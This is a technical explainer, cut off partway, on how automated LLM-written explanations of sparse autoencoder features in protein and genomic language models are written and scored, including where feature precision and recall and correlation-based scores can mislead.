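# Testing automated explanations of sparse autoencoder features in protein and DNA language models

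## What the features are and what an explanation of one claims

A protein language model is a neural network that learns from protein sequences much as a chatbot's underlying model learns from text. A genomic language model does the same with DNA. Biologists use both to predict what a protein looks like, what it does, or whether a mutation will harm it. These models represent each position in a sequence as a long list of numbers that nobody can interpret directly. Since about 2024, several groups have tried to make these numbers interpretable with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that represent a model's internal activity as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a feature. A dictionary usually holds thousands of features, far more than a laboratory can study by hand, so researchers now have large language models write a short explanation of what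 activates each one. These explanations can be wrong in ways that are hard to spot, because few people can read protein sequences.

### Protein and genomic language models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, each called a residue. Cells use twenty common kinds, and biologists write each kind as a letter, so a protein of 300 residues is a string of 300 letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and most of its function depends on that shape. Protein language models treat each residue as a token, just as text models treat a word or part of a word.

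Most of them train by masking. The training program hides some residues at random and the model predicts them from the rest. Yoo, in *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a set of slides on the preprint of the same name, writes the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,M}\Big[-\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus M})\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $x_{\setminus M}$ is the visible part of the sequence. The loss falls when the model gives the true residues a high probability, and it uses no labels for structure or function. Evolution has kept some residues fixed and changed others together, so a model that recognises the kind of protein will predict the hidden residues better. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites evidence that these models mostly store such co-evolving patterns and learn little of the physics of folding.

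Much of the early SAE work used ESM-2, which Meta's researchers trained on UniRef50, a collection in which one sequence represents each group of close relatives. Biohub, a research organisation, released the successor, ESMC, in three sizes, the largest with 6 billion parameters in 80 layers. According to Biohub's *ESMC* model card, the training data comprised about 2.5 billion clusters of similar sequences, most of them from large metagenomic collections, which come from DNA sampled from the environment.

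Evo 2 is the main genomic example. Its tokens are single nucleotides, and it predicts each one from those before it. *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, the page for its published SAE, lists 40 billion parameters and a context of a million nucleotides. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 9 trillion base pairs. Unlike a masked protein model, which can use the sequence on both sides of a residue, Evo 2 can use only what came before. A feature therefore cannot respond to the end of a gene until the model reaches it, and the feature's activations may come after the pattern that causes them.

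### The sparse autoencoder

At each layer the model holds a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers for every residue or nucleotide. An SAE takes one such vector at a time. Kim and Nam (2026), in *SAE-RNA*, use the traditional form on a language model for RNA:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + c$$

The first equation is the encoder. It multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix, adds a constant and sets every negative result to zero, which gives a vector $f$ with many more entries than $x$. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds $x$ from $f$. Written out, the reconstruction is a weighted sum,

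$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

in which $f_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $d_j$, a column of $W_d$, is the direction that feature $j$ adds. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

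Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, drop the penalty and instead keep only the $k$ largest entries:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The loss is then just the reconstruction error. The SAE for Evo 2, described in Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, applies the same rule across a whole batch of positions at once, so some positions get more active features than others.

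The dictionaries are large. For the smallest ESM-2, Simon and Zou expanded 320 numbers per residue into 10,240 features. For ESMC, Hu, Cheng and colleagues report 2,560 numbers and 16,384 features, 64 of them active at each residue, in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026). *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) reports 32,768 features for 4,096 numbers in the Evo 2 dictionary.

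Under top-k, only the $k$ features that match a residue best can fire, so a feature can match fairly well and still read zero. Adams and colleagues also note that top-k may increase feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on inputs that a more specific one already covers. An absorbed "kinase" feature would fire on most kinases but not on those that have a feature of their own. An explainer given only the kinases on which the feature fires would have no evidence of these exceptions.

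Neither loss rewards a feature for matching a biological concept. Gujral, who trained SAEs on protein models, told MIT News that "you aren't training it to be interpretable" and that interpretability results from the pressure towards sparsity. But single units in ordinary SAEs often mix several concepts, which is why Liu, Lei and colleagues built a modified version, ProtSAE. How finely the features divide up biology also depends on the size of the dictionary, which an engineer chooses. In an example from Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders*, a small dictionary might have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one has separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops. There is no particular reason for these divisions to match those in a database of families.

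### What a feature looks like along a sequence

For a protein of $L$ residues, the model and SAE together give each feature $L$ activations, most of them usually zero. Plotted along the sequence, they form a profile. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (Guan, He and Zhang, 2025) shows an easy-to-read profile from a small DNA model, in which one feature's activations along 500 bases of human chromosome 14 peak at the cytosines (C).

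Protein features fire in more varied patterns. Adams and colleagues sort them by rule into point features, which fire on single residues; periodic features, which fire at regular intervals; motif features, which fire over a contiguous stretch; and domain features, which fire over nearly the whole sequence. *ESMC SAE Features*, the published set of explanations for ESMC, describes similar patterns. According to these explanations, feature 7 spikes at every seventh residue of coiled coils, which are long helices that wind around one another and have a seven-residue repeat. Feature 9 fires on the repeats of collagen, in which every third residue is glycine, but stays near zero on the glycines.

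Deciding whether a feature fires *on a protein* requires reducing its activation profile to a single number and choosing a threshold. When writing explanations, Simon and Zou use the highest activation anywhere in the protein, after rescaling each feature so that its maximum over 50,000 proteins is 1. Averaging over the sequence instead would give much less weight to a feature that fires on two residues out of four hundred. The threshold can greatly change how many proteins a feature fires on. If every non-zero activation counts, the rarest feature in *ESMC SAE Features* fires on 1.4 million proteins and the most common on about 208 million, the entire reference collection. A high threshold keeps only the proteins with activations near the feature's maximum.

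### Why these features need explanations

A person can often interpret a text model's feature without an explanation. If ten sentences with the active words highlighted all mention bridges, the reader will notice. The same display for a protein feature is ten strings of capital letters. One common pattern is glycine, any four residues, glycine, lysine, then serine or threonine. A biochemist would recognize it as the P-loop, which binds the phosphates of ATP. Most other people would not notice a pattern, and many patterns have no name that even a biochemist would know.

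Adams and colleagues call the language of proteins "more cryptic" than natural language, so they hope the features may reveal undiscovered patterns. But *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of small antibody fragments, reports that interpreting features still relies heavily on manual analysis by experts. RNA is even harder to interpret. Kim and Nam argue that RNA motifs cannot be inferred reliably from the sequence alone, because much depends on how the strand pairs with itself, so they give the explainer both the sequence and its structure (stem, hairpin, internal loop and so on).

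Explanations of these features are also harder to check. Someone who reads "protein kinases" next to ten kinases has no way of noticing that all ten come from one branch of the kinases. Such a gap is easier to notice in ordinary text, where someone who reads "the word *bridge*" next to ten sentences about river crossings may well wonder about dental bridges.

### Families and the databases that name them

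Proteins that descend from a common ancestor form a family, and they usually share a fold and a similar function. Families divide into subfamilies. For example, protein kinases, which attach phosphate groups to other proteins, include a branch that acts on tyrosine and others that act on serine or threonine, with finer branches below those. Explanations also very often mention two smaller units, domains and motifs. A domain is a part of a protein chain that folds on its own and recurs in different proteins. A motif is a short conserved pattern, often around the site where the protein carries out its chemical reaction.

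The names come mostly from a few databases. Swiss-Prot is the part of UniProt whose entries human curators have reviewed. It describes whole proteins and also marks individual residues, such as those that bind a metal. Pfam defines each of its families by a statistical profile of aligned members, and a new sequence belongs if it matches the profile well enough. InterPro combines Pfam with similar databases and arranges many of the entries as families and subfamilies. Gene Ontology, by contrast, is a controlled vocabulary for what a protein does at the molecular level, which biological process it contributes to, and where in the cell it is active. Unrelated families can share a term, and close relatives can have different ones, so "binds ATP" and "belongs to the protein kinase family" describe different sets of proteins, even though most kinases are in both.

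These vocabularies are coarse compared with the features. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the main database of short motifs in eukaryotes held only about 350 curated entries as of 2025. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* found that SAE features can be finer than existing database entries, down to parts of domains. An explainer that has only a family name available will probably use it, even if the feature responds to an unnamed part of the family.

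### How the explanation gets written

Simon and Zou's pipeline, which uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the explainer, is fairly representative, though others differ in detail. For each feature, they first scan 50,000 Swiss-Prot entries and group the proteins by highest activation into ten equal ranges of the scale. They take ten proteins from the top range and two from each of the others, then add ten random proteins on which the feature doesn't activate. They select proteins slightly differently for rare features and drop those with too few strong examples.

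Each protein becomes a row in a table, with its sequence, name, organism, family, domains, binding sites, catalytic activity and Gene Ontology functions. The row also includes the protein's maximum activation, the positions where the feature is active, and the amino acids at those positions. Claude is prompted to describe, as concisely as possible, the properties that would predict activation in unseen proteins, and to write a one-sentence summary that starts "The feature activates on". A scorer can then use the stored text to predict activations on other proteins.

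Kim and Nam give their explainer, GPT-5, more processed evidence: the base composition of the active spans, their most common short runs of letters, a measure of where in the sequence they fall, and a list of known RNA motifs for comparison. They report only features that fire on at least ten distinct sequences. For ESMC, Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* describes an agentic pipeline that maps each feature onto known biology from protein databases. Yoo shows this pipeline as a loop in which several GPT-5 agents propose a hypothesis, check it on held-out data and revise it. The stored record for each ESMC feature has a summary, a description of the activation pattern, one of 14 categories and a list of example families.

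The choice of proteins in the table limits what the explainer can find. Suppose a feature fires on half of a family, and the silent half makes up 1% of all the proteins on which the feature reads zero. Ten random silent proteins will then include none from that half about 90% of the time ($0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$). When that happens, the explainer sees family members that fire and unrelated proteins that don't, so "fires on this family" fits the table perfectly. Relatives with middling activations might give it a hint, but it sees no family members at zero. A loop with held-out data helps only if those data include some of them.

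### The separate claims in one explanation

Simon and Zou print Claude's full explanation of feature 9047 in the fourth layer of ESM-2, which covers which sequences activate the feature, at which positions and how strongly. According to the explanation, activations are highest in glycosyltransferases, enzymes that transfer sugars, and particularly in glycogen synthases. Claude describes the feature as active at roughly residues 280 to 450, on glycine, alanine or proline, frequently where the sugar-carrying nucleotide binds. It gives activation levels of 0.9 to 1.0 for these enzymes, 0.3 to 0.8 for other enzymes with similar binding patterns, and zero for proteins with no sugar- or nucleotide-binding function.

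Any of these could be wrong even if the others were right. For example, the feature might fire on exactly the right enzymes but at a different site, and a test that used only each protein's maximum activation would not detect the error.

The verb in an explanation often adds a claim about how the model uses the feature. For example, "detects the sugar-binding site" suggests that the model uses the feature to represent that site when it predicts residues. But Claude's table contained only activations, which depend on the encoder. The feature's effect on the model depends on the direction $d_j$ that it adds back and on how later layers respond. Testing that effect requires an intervention, which means changing the activation and measuring how the output changes.

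Explanations also contain a lot of general biochemistry. The explanation of feature 0 in *ESMC SAE Features* names the Nudix box, a motif in a family of enzymes that cut phosphate bonds, and adds that such motifs bind magnesium ions and hold pyrophosphate in position. Whether these statements about the enzymes are true doesn't depend on the feature, so confirming them doesn't show that the explanation is correct.

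### Feature recall and feature precision

The claim about which sequences is where a family name goes wrong, and it has an exact form. Fix a population $U$ of sequences, for example all of Swiss-Prot. Let $E$ be the members of $U$ that belong to the class the explanation names. Let $A$ be the sequences on which the feature fires, so that with activation $a(s,i)$ at position $i$ of sequence $s$ and a threshold $\tau$,

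$$A = \{\, s \in U : \max_i a(s,i) > \tau \,\}$$

Then

$$\text{feature recall} = \frac{|A \cap E|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{feature precision} = \frac{|A \cap E|}{|A|}$$

Feature recall is the share of the named class on which the feature fires. Feature precision is the share of the feature's firings that fall inside the named class. An explanation is over-broad if it names a class larger than what the feature detects, which lowers feature recall. It is over-narrow if it leaves out part of what the feature fires on, which lowers feature precision.

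Suppose a feature's explanation is "protein kinases", and the feature fires on 300 of the 1,000 kinases in a population and on 20 other proteins. Feature recall is 0.30 and feature precision is 300/320, or about 0.94. The explanation is over-broad because the feature does not fire on 70% of kinases, but a list of top examples would make it look excellent because nearly all the proteins the feature fires on are kinases. If a feature fired on all glycosyltransferases and its explanation named only glycogen synthases, recall would be high and precision low. Both can be low if the explanation names a class that only partly overlaps with what the feature detects.

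Neither number is very useful alone. The explanation "all proteins" has a feature precision of 1 for every feature, because no firing can fall outside it. An explanation that names only one protein on which the feature fires has a feature recall of 1. Widening $E$ can never lower precision, so an explainer can raise precision by adding families to the list, though it may lose recall. The explanation of ESMC feature 9 covers collagen repeats, transmembrane helices and proline- or glycine-rich stretches, so high precision there would not show that anyone had worked out what the feature detects.

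Combined scores can also hide the problem. Adams and colleagues label a feature family-specific if its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, exceeds 0.7 for some InterPro family. This is a reasonable way to find features related to families, but a feature with perfect precision needs a recall of only 0.54 to pass, so it could get the label and still miss nearly half of the family.

Both figures depend on $\tau$ and $U$, and mean little unless the tester states them. Raising $\tau$ shrinks $A$, which lowers recall or leaves it unchanged. Precision depends heavily on how common the class is. If a feature fires on 30% of a family and on 0.1% of everything else, its precision is above 0.99 in a test set where half the sequences belong to the family, and about 0.23 in a population where one in a thousand does. Near-duplicate sequences can inflate recall. If one heavily sequenced branch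 supplies most of $E$, a feature that fires only on that branch will seem to cover the family. Adams and colleagues reduce this problem by clustering Swiss-Prot at 30% sequence identity before they test for families. $E$ also relies on the database's labels, so it leaves out class members that the database hasn't labelled.

Precision and recall have different meanings in different papers, which can mislead anyone who compares results. The definitions above treat the feature as the predictor and the class as the truth. Simon and Zou, and Guan and colleagues, do the same when they compare features with databases, although they count residues or annotated domains rather than whole sequences. Other authors treat the explanation as the predictor and the feature's firing as the truth, which is natural when a scorer reads the explanation and guesses which sequences the feature will fire on. Their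 precision is $|A \cap E| / |E|$, which is called feature recall here, and their recall is feature precision. The kinase explanation above would have a precision of 0.30 in their terms and 0.94 under the definitions here. From here on, the feature is always the predictor, so an over-broad explanation means low feature recall.

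## Predicting activations on unseen proteins from the explanation

A correct explanation should let someone who has never seen the feature's activations predict them on new proteins. Most automatic tests of explanations rely on this. A second language model, the scorer, reads the explanation and a set of sequences and predicts where, or how strongly, the feature fires. A program then compares these predictions with the real activations. Researchers first built such tests for text models, and the protein versions keep most of the design.

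### Simulation scoring

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in 2023 to check the explanations that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2, an older text model. It then became the usual test for SAE features too, according to Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. For a protein feature, the steps would be:

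1. Choose sequences that the explainer has not seen. The usual sample mixes sequences on which the feature fires most strongly with others picked at random.
2. Run the protein model and the SAE on them, and record the feature's activation at every residue.
3. Give the scorer the explanation and the sequences, but no activations, and have it predict a strength for every residue.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

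If $a_i$ is the real activation at position $i$, $p_i$ the predicted one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar p$ their averages, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation $r$ is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 when the two have no linear relationship. The formula subtracts each set's average and divides by its spread, so doubling every prediction leaves $r$ unchanged. A high score therefore supports what an explanation implies about where the feature is stronger or weaker, but doesn't confirm specific activation levels such as "0.9 to 1.0".

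Paulo and colleagues argue that simulation scoring concentrates on examples where the feature fires, although these make up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for an SAE feature, and does not test whether the explanation is also correct for contexts where the feature is inactive.

Predicting activations on unseen proteins can fail to penalize explanations that are too broad. Suppose a feature fires only on the catalytic loop of tyrosine kinases. One explainer writes "the catalytic loop of tyrosine kinases" and another writes "the catalytic loop of protein kinases". Both explanations lead the scorer to the same predictions on any tyrosine kinase, so they get the same $r$, even though the second is wrong about most kinases. Adding random proteins changes this only if they include a kinase that isn't a tyrosine kinase.

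The sample is skewed partly because simulation is expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulating 100,000 features with Llama 70B, an open model, on 100 short text excerpts per feature costs about $3,600 if the scorer handles all positions in one pass. The one-pass method needs probabilities that the providers of the best closed models don't release. Scoring token by token works with any model but costs about $18,700. At these prices, testers can afford only a few examples per feature, and a small random sample would contain hardly any on which a sparse feature fires.

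### Detection and fuzzing

As an alternative, Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate sequences where the feature fires from sequences where it doesn't. They reason that an SAE feature is zero almost everywhere, so predicting whether it is on or off captures most of the variation in its activations.

In detection scoring, the scorer reads the explanation and a few whole sequences, and says whether the feature activates on each. The short output lowers the cost to about $590 per 100,000 features, so testers can include weak activations as well as strong ones. To compare ways of writing explanations, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating excerpts per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which tests explanations in a structured language, uses 50 of each, all 32 tokens long, and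 shows the scorer five at a time.

Detection measures the share of firing sequences the scorer gets right and the share of silent sequences it gets right. If the scorer answers yes for exactly the members of the named class $E$, the first rate equals feature precision, and the second falls as more of the silent sequences belong to $E$. An over-broad explanation lowers only the second rate, and only if the tester's silent sequences include members of $E$, which random ones rarely do.

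The range of activation strengths also matters, both for writing explanations and for testing them. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from only the strongest examples were concise and good at rejecting non-activating text, but much less accurate on weaker activations. Explanations written from the whole range were more accurate on these, though some were too broad to be meaningful. A test that used only the strongest examples would have missed the drop in accuracy. For example, a protein feature might fire at 0.9 on one enzyme family and at 0.4 on several others. An explanation that named only the first family would do very well on the strongest examples, even though it misses the other families.

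Fuzzing is similar to detection but works on individual tokens, which in a protein would be residues. The tester highlights tokens in each sequence, correctly in some sequences and wrongly in others, and the scorer judges which highlights fit the explanation. This tests an explanation's claim about location, but an explanation that is too broad can still score well. If a feature fires on the glycines of collagen, the explanation "fires on glycine" is enough to tell correct highlights from random ones. The same explanation would do badly in detection, because nearly every protein contains glycine. Paulo and colleagues recommend running both tests for this reason.

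They also had people rate 81 explanations on 700 excerpts. Fuzzing agreed best with these ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Two scores that take less compute did much worse, at 0.34 and 0.32. The raters chose from four options, ranging from "not related to the text" to a correct description of the activation. A rater who saw the explanation "protein kinases" next to a tyrosine kinase could reasonably pick a high option every time, so agreement with people is weak evidence that a score detects over-broad explanations.

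All of these tests assume that the scorer can tell whether a sequence fits the explanation. It usually can with English text, but it has to recognise a protein from a string of 400 letters before it can apply an explanation such as "glycosyltransferases". If it fails, a correct explanation gets a low score. One solution is to give the scorer a description of each protein along with the sequence, which makes the task feasible but changes what the score measures.

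### InterPLM's test of Claude's explanations

Simon and Zou adapted simulation scoring to whole proteins. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to write the explanations and to score them. As the scorer, it predicts a feature's maximum activation on each protein instead of its activation at each residue.

They selected 1,200 features at random, which they put at about 10%. They excluded any feature for which they could not find 20 proteins with a maximum activation above 0.7, so the results don't cover features that fire strongly on only a handful of proteins in their sample. For each feature, Claude wrote its explanation from the sample described in the previous section, about 40 proteins across the range of activation levels. (The recipe adds up to 38, ten of them silent.)

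Simon and Zou then took a separate set of proteins that matched the first in size and spread of activation levels. They gave Claude its explanation of the feature, the Swiss-Prot record of each new protein and an empty table, and asked it to fill in each protein's maximum activation. The median Pearson correlation between Claude's predictions and the real values, computed separately for each of the 1,200 features, was 0.72. These figures come from the 2024 preprint of their paper, which was later published in *Nature Methods*.

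In the examples Simon and Zou print, an explanation that names the Nudix box scored 0.98, while one about leucine-rich repeats and metal-binding motifs scored 0.70. Claude did less well at predicting a feature that responds to a particular kind of helix made of beta strands, which occurs in proteins with many different functions. They suggest this may be because the helix has no Swiss-Prot annotation.

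A correlation of 0.72 means that the predictions account for about half of the variance ($0.72^2 \approx 0.52$). The sampling makes this easier to reach. If each of the 38 proteins is placed at the middle of its activation range, a scorer that gave one number to the 28 proteins on which the feature fires, and a lower number to the other ten, would get $r = 0.71$. A scorer that gave one number to the ten strongest proteins and a lower number to all the others would get 0.75. So the median explanation did about as well as a correct yes-or-no answer would have, with no information about degrees of activation. Claude may well have made more graded but noisier predictions, which could give the same correlation. But 0.72 alone is not good evidence for the parts of an explanation that concern medium activations, such as "0.3 to 0.8 for other enzymes with similar binding patterns".

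The sample is also very different from a real collection of proteins because about three quarters of its proteins activate the feature. A scorer that wrongly predicted activation on 2% of unrelated proteins would probably make no such mistake on the ten test proteins that don't activate it, but would make about a thousand across 50,000 proteins.

### What the scorer could look up

For each test protein, Claude received a Swiss-Prot record with the same types of annotations as the table used to write the explanation, including the protein's name, its family and a written summary of its function. Claude could therefore often make its prediction by comparing the wording of the explanation with that of the record.

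Claude's explanation of feature 9047, the glycosyltransferase feature from the previous section, mentions "glycogen synthases (GlgA)", and GlgA is a gene name. When a test protein's record lists GlgA under gene names and glycogen synthase under protein name, Claude can predict a high activation without any information from the sequence. The correlation for this feature was 0.80. The explanation may be accurate, but the correlation mostly shows that the feature's activations follow the annotation and that Claude described this link correctly.

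The 0.72 is therefore best read as a result for well-annotated proteins. It does not measure how well the same explanations would predict activations on, for example, metagenomic proteins, most of which have no name or known function. The metadata can also lower a score, because if a record omits a domain the protein has, Claude may predict zero where the feature correctly fires. So it is unknown how much the 0.72 would change if the scorer had only the sequence, or even whether a particular feature's score would rise or fall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a current model might recognise enough proteins from their sequences to make a sequence-only test worthwhile.

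The metadata also affects the interpretation of a second result. Simon and Zou found a correlation of only 0.11 between the accuracy of an explanation and how well its feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. For instance, feature 1503 matches one class of bacterial outer-membrane barrels almost perfectly, but its explanation scored 0.73, lower than the explanation of feature 9047, which matches no Swiss-Prot concept. They conclude that Claude can describe many features well whether or not database annotations capture them.

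That is true of the annotations in the concept comparison, which are mostly labels on particular stretches of the protein. But according to the preprint's list of metadata fields, Claude also received protein names, families, catalytic activity and functional summaries, none of which were used in the concept comparison. A feature can match no labelled region and still follow a family name closely. The 0.11 shows that explanations can succeed where region labels fail, but not that they succeed without annotations.

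The set of test proteins may also give away information about the feature. Claude received the proteins together, and about a quarter of them (ten) came from the top of the activation range. If those ten all belong to one family and the rest are a mixture, a scorer might guess that the feature is related to that family even if the explanation is useless. Repeating the test with explanations of other features would measure this effect. Paulo and colleagues make such a comparison for text, using random explanations. The difference between the score with the feature's own explanation and the score with the others is the part that comes from the explanation, and it would be more informative than 0.72 alone.

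The proteins used for scoring may be close relatives of the ones the explainer saw. Swiss-Prot contains many versions of the same protein from different species, some nearly identical. An explainer might see glycogen synthase from one gut bacterium, and the scorer might then get glycogen synthase from another. Success on the second protein would show that the explanation covers near copies of the examples, but not that it extends to distant members of the family, which matters most when the explanation uses the family's name. The preprint does not describe a homology split, which would have addressed this by grouping the 50,000 proteins by sequence similarity and assigning whole groups to either the explainer or the scorer.

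### Right proteins, wrong residues

In their first prompt, Simon and Zou request an explanation that would predict both a protein's maximum activation and the amino acids at the most active positions. In the second, they ask Claude to predict only the maximum, so the score doesn't test what the explanation implies about location.

This can hide a large error. Protein kinases have a glycine-rich loop near the start of the kinase domain, which helps hold ATP, and a catalytic aspartate roughly a hundred residues later. Suppose a feature fires on a single residue in the loop, but its explanation places the activation at the aspartate. The test uses four kinases and two unrelated proteins, each 300 residues long.

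| Protein | Real maximum | Predicted maximum | Residue where the feature fires | Residue predicted from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinase 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 15 | 130 |
| Kinase 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 18 | 133 |
| Kinase 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 14 | 127 |
| Kinase 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 16 | 131 |
| Unrelated 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | none | none |
| Unrelated 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | none | 90 |

The correlation between the two columns of maxima is

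$$r = \frac{0.760}{\sqrt{0.773 \times 0.775}} \approx 0.98$$

This would equal the best score among Simon and Zou's printed examples. But when the activations are compared residue by residue over all 1,800 positions, the real and predicted activations never fall on the same residue, so the sum of their products is zero and $r$ is about $-0.002$. Simulation at each residue or fuzzing would reveal that the explanation is right about which proteins activate the feature but wrong about every site.

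An explanation of a real feature can easily name the wrong part of a protein and still predict the protein's maximum activation well. Simon and Zou describe three features in ESM-2 that fire on different parts of the kinase binding site, one on a helix and strand just before the catalytic loop and the others on separate regions near the loop. Each feature still reaches activations above 0.8 on the proteins that most strongly activate the other two. If Claude had swapped the locations in their explanations, the results of a test of protein maxima on those proteins would barely have changed. The printed explanation of another kinase feature, 8704, specifies the "proton acceptor residues" of the active site and has a correlation of 0.75, which is much stronger evidence for "kinase" than for "proton acceptor".

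A test at each residue would require the scorer to find the relevant site in each sequence, and it could fail at that even with a correct explanation. Biologists number residues from the start of each protein, so the same site can be residue 15 in one kinase and residue 400 in another that has extra domains in front. Fuzzing is easier because the scorer only has to judge a site that the tester has already marked. Swiss-Prot's site annotations would also help, but they would again let the scorer look up the answer.

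### Explanations from a comparison with known properties

Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, also used Claude to explain SAE features. According to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, they had Claude compare the features' activations with known properties of each protein, such as its molecular function, family and location in the cell. Claude then described in plain English what each feature responds to. The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent* also lists protein names and related pathways among the annotations.

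MIT News gives an example of such an explanation, which describes a feature as detecting "proteins involved in transmembrane transport of ions or amino acids", particularly in the plasma membrane. It combines a function with a location, both taken from the annotations that Claude compared. Many families of transporters fit this description, and they needn't share an ancestor or have similar sequences. The feature might respond to nearly all of them, or only to one large family whose members happen to have these annotations.

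An explanation has to be tested on new proteins, because Claude chose its wording to fit the ones it compared. In a detection test, a scorer would read the explanation and predict which unseen proteins activate the feature. These proteins would include transporters from families absent from Claude's comparison. If the scorer also received each protein's function and cellular location, it could answer by matching those terms to the explanation, as with the Swiss-Prot records in Simon and Zou's test.

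### Keeping the best of several explanations

Banerjee, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models*, use prediction both to choose explanations and to judge them. They explain ESM-2's own neurons, without training an SAE. This matters when comparing their results with those for SAE features, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things that no single sentence would cover. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations of neurons in text models scored significantly lower than explanations of SAE features.

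Banerjee and colleagues began with 500,000 UniProt sequences, along with their annotations and calculated properties such as molecular weight and charge. For each neuron, GPT-4.1-nano receives the proteins that activate the neuron most strongly and generates several one-sentence explanations, using a high temperature to make them vary. Its instructions are to focus on one or two properties that the strongest examples share, and it receives no proteins that leave the neuron inactive.

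The scorer is a version of Longformer, a language model for long inputs, which they fine-tuned for the task. It reads a candidate explanation $h$, a sequence $x_j$ and that protein's annotations $f_j$, and predicts the neuron's activation $\phi(x_j)$ on a scale from 0 to 10. Like Simon and Zou, they use one activation for the whole protein. The pipeline keeps the candidate with the highest correlation on a set of validation proteins:

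$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h}\; \mathrm{Corr}\big(S(h, x_j, f_j),\, \phi(x_j)\big)$$

where $S$ is the scorer's prediction. One of the resulting explanations describes proteins with tryptophan synthase activity and negative GRAVY scores. GRAVY is a measure of how water-repelling a protein is on average. Both properties can appear in the annotations that the scorer receives, so it could apply this explanation without using the sequence.

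A general-purpose scorer's only information about a particular neuron is the explanation, but a scorer fine-tuned on the neurons' real activations can also learn about them directly. Banerjee and colleagues' prompt includes each neuron's identifier. If the same neurons appear in training and in scoring, the scorer could learn which proteins activate, say, neuron 467 of layer 7 and predict them regardless of the explanation. That would raise the scores of good and bad candidate explanations alike and make the choice between them less reliable. Swapping the explanations while keeping the identifiers would show how much the scorer relies on the text.

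The selection step itself also inflates the winning score. Each candidate's correlation on the validation proteins is partly luck, since some explanations happen to suit that particular sample. Taking the highest value favours good explanations and lucky ones. Suppose $m$ candidates all have the same true correlation $\rho$, and their measured values scatter around it with independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. Then the winner's expected score is approximately

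$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j r_j\big] \approx \rho + c_m\,\sigma, \qquad \sigma \approx \frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

where $n$ is the number of validation proteins and $c_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten candidates. With $\rho = 0.5$ and 38 proteins, $\sigma$ is about 0.12, so the winner would score about 0.69 on average although no candidate is better than 0.5. Ten worthless explanations, with $\rho = 0$, would produce a winner at about 0.25.

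In practice, the candidates' errors are correlated, because the candidates are all tested on the same proteins and often use similar words. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the inflation by about 30%. Using more proteins has a much larger effect. With 1,000 unrelated proteins, the winner in the first example would score about 0.54. If the 1,000 proteins came from a few dozen families, they would provide less independent evidence, and the inflation would be larger than the formula gives.

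Keeping the best candidate is a sensible way to find a better explanation, and the winner is probably better than an average candidate. But using the same validation score to estimate how good the explanation is introduces bias. Banerjee and colleagues report no score for their chosen explanations on a third set of proteins, so the correlations used to select the explanations can't show how accurate they are. They warn that the explainer may produce oversimplified or invented descriptions, and suggest that people assess the explanations in future work. Simon and Zou's 0.72 does not have this particular bias, because Claude wrote only one explanation per feature.

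Revising an explanation can inflate its score, just as selection can. In the ESMC pipeline that Yoo describes, agents check a hypothesis on held-out data and revise it. After the first revision, those data have influenced the explanation, so they are no longer really held out. A tester can avoid this by setting aside a final group of proteins before the explainer starts and scoring the finished explanation on it once. This split also has to keep homologous proteins together, because an explanation that fits the validation proteins by luck will probably fit their close relatives too.

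## How far automatic scores can be trusted

An explanation's score depends partly on factors unrelated to whether the explanation is true, such as which sequences the tester picks and what information the scorer already has about them. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured some of these effects by varying the choices in a scoring pipeline one at a time. They used SAE features from two text models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, so their results apply to proteins only by analogy.

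### How much each choice moves the score

Each experiment used roughly 250 features and changed one of the following:

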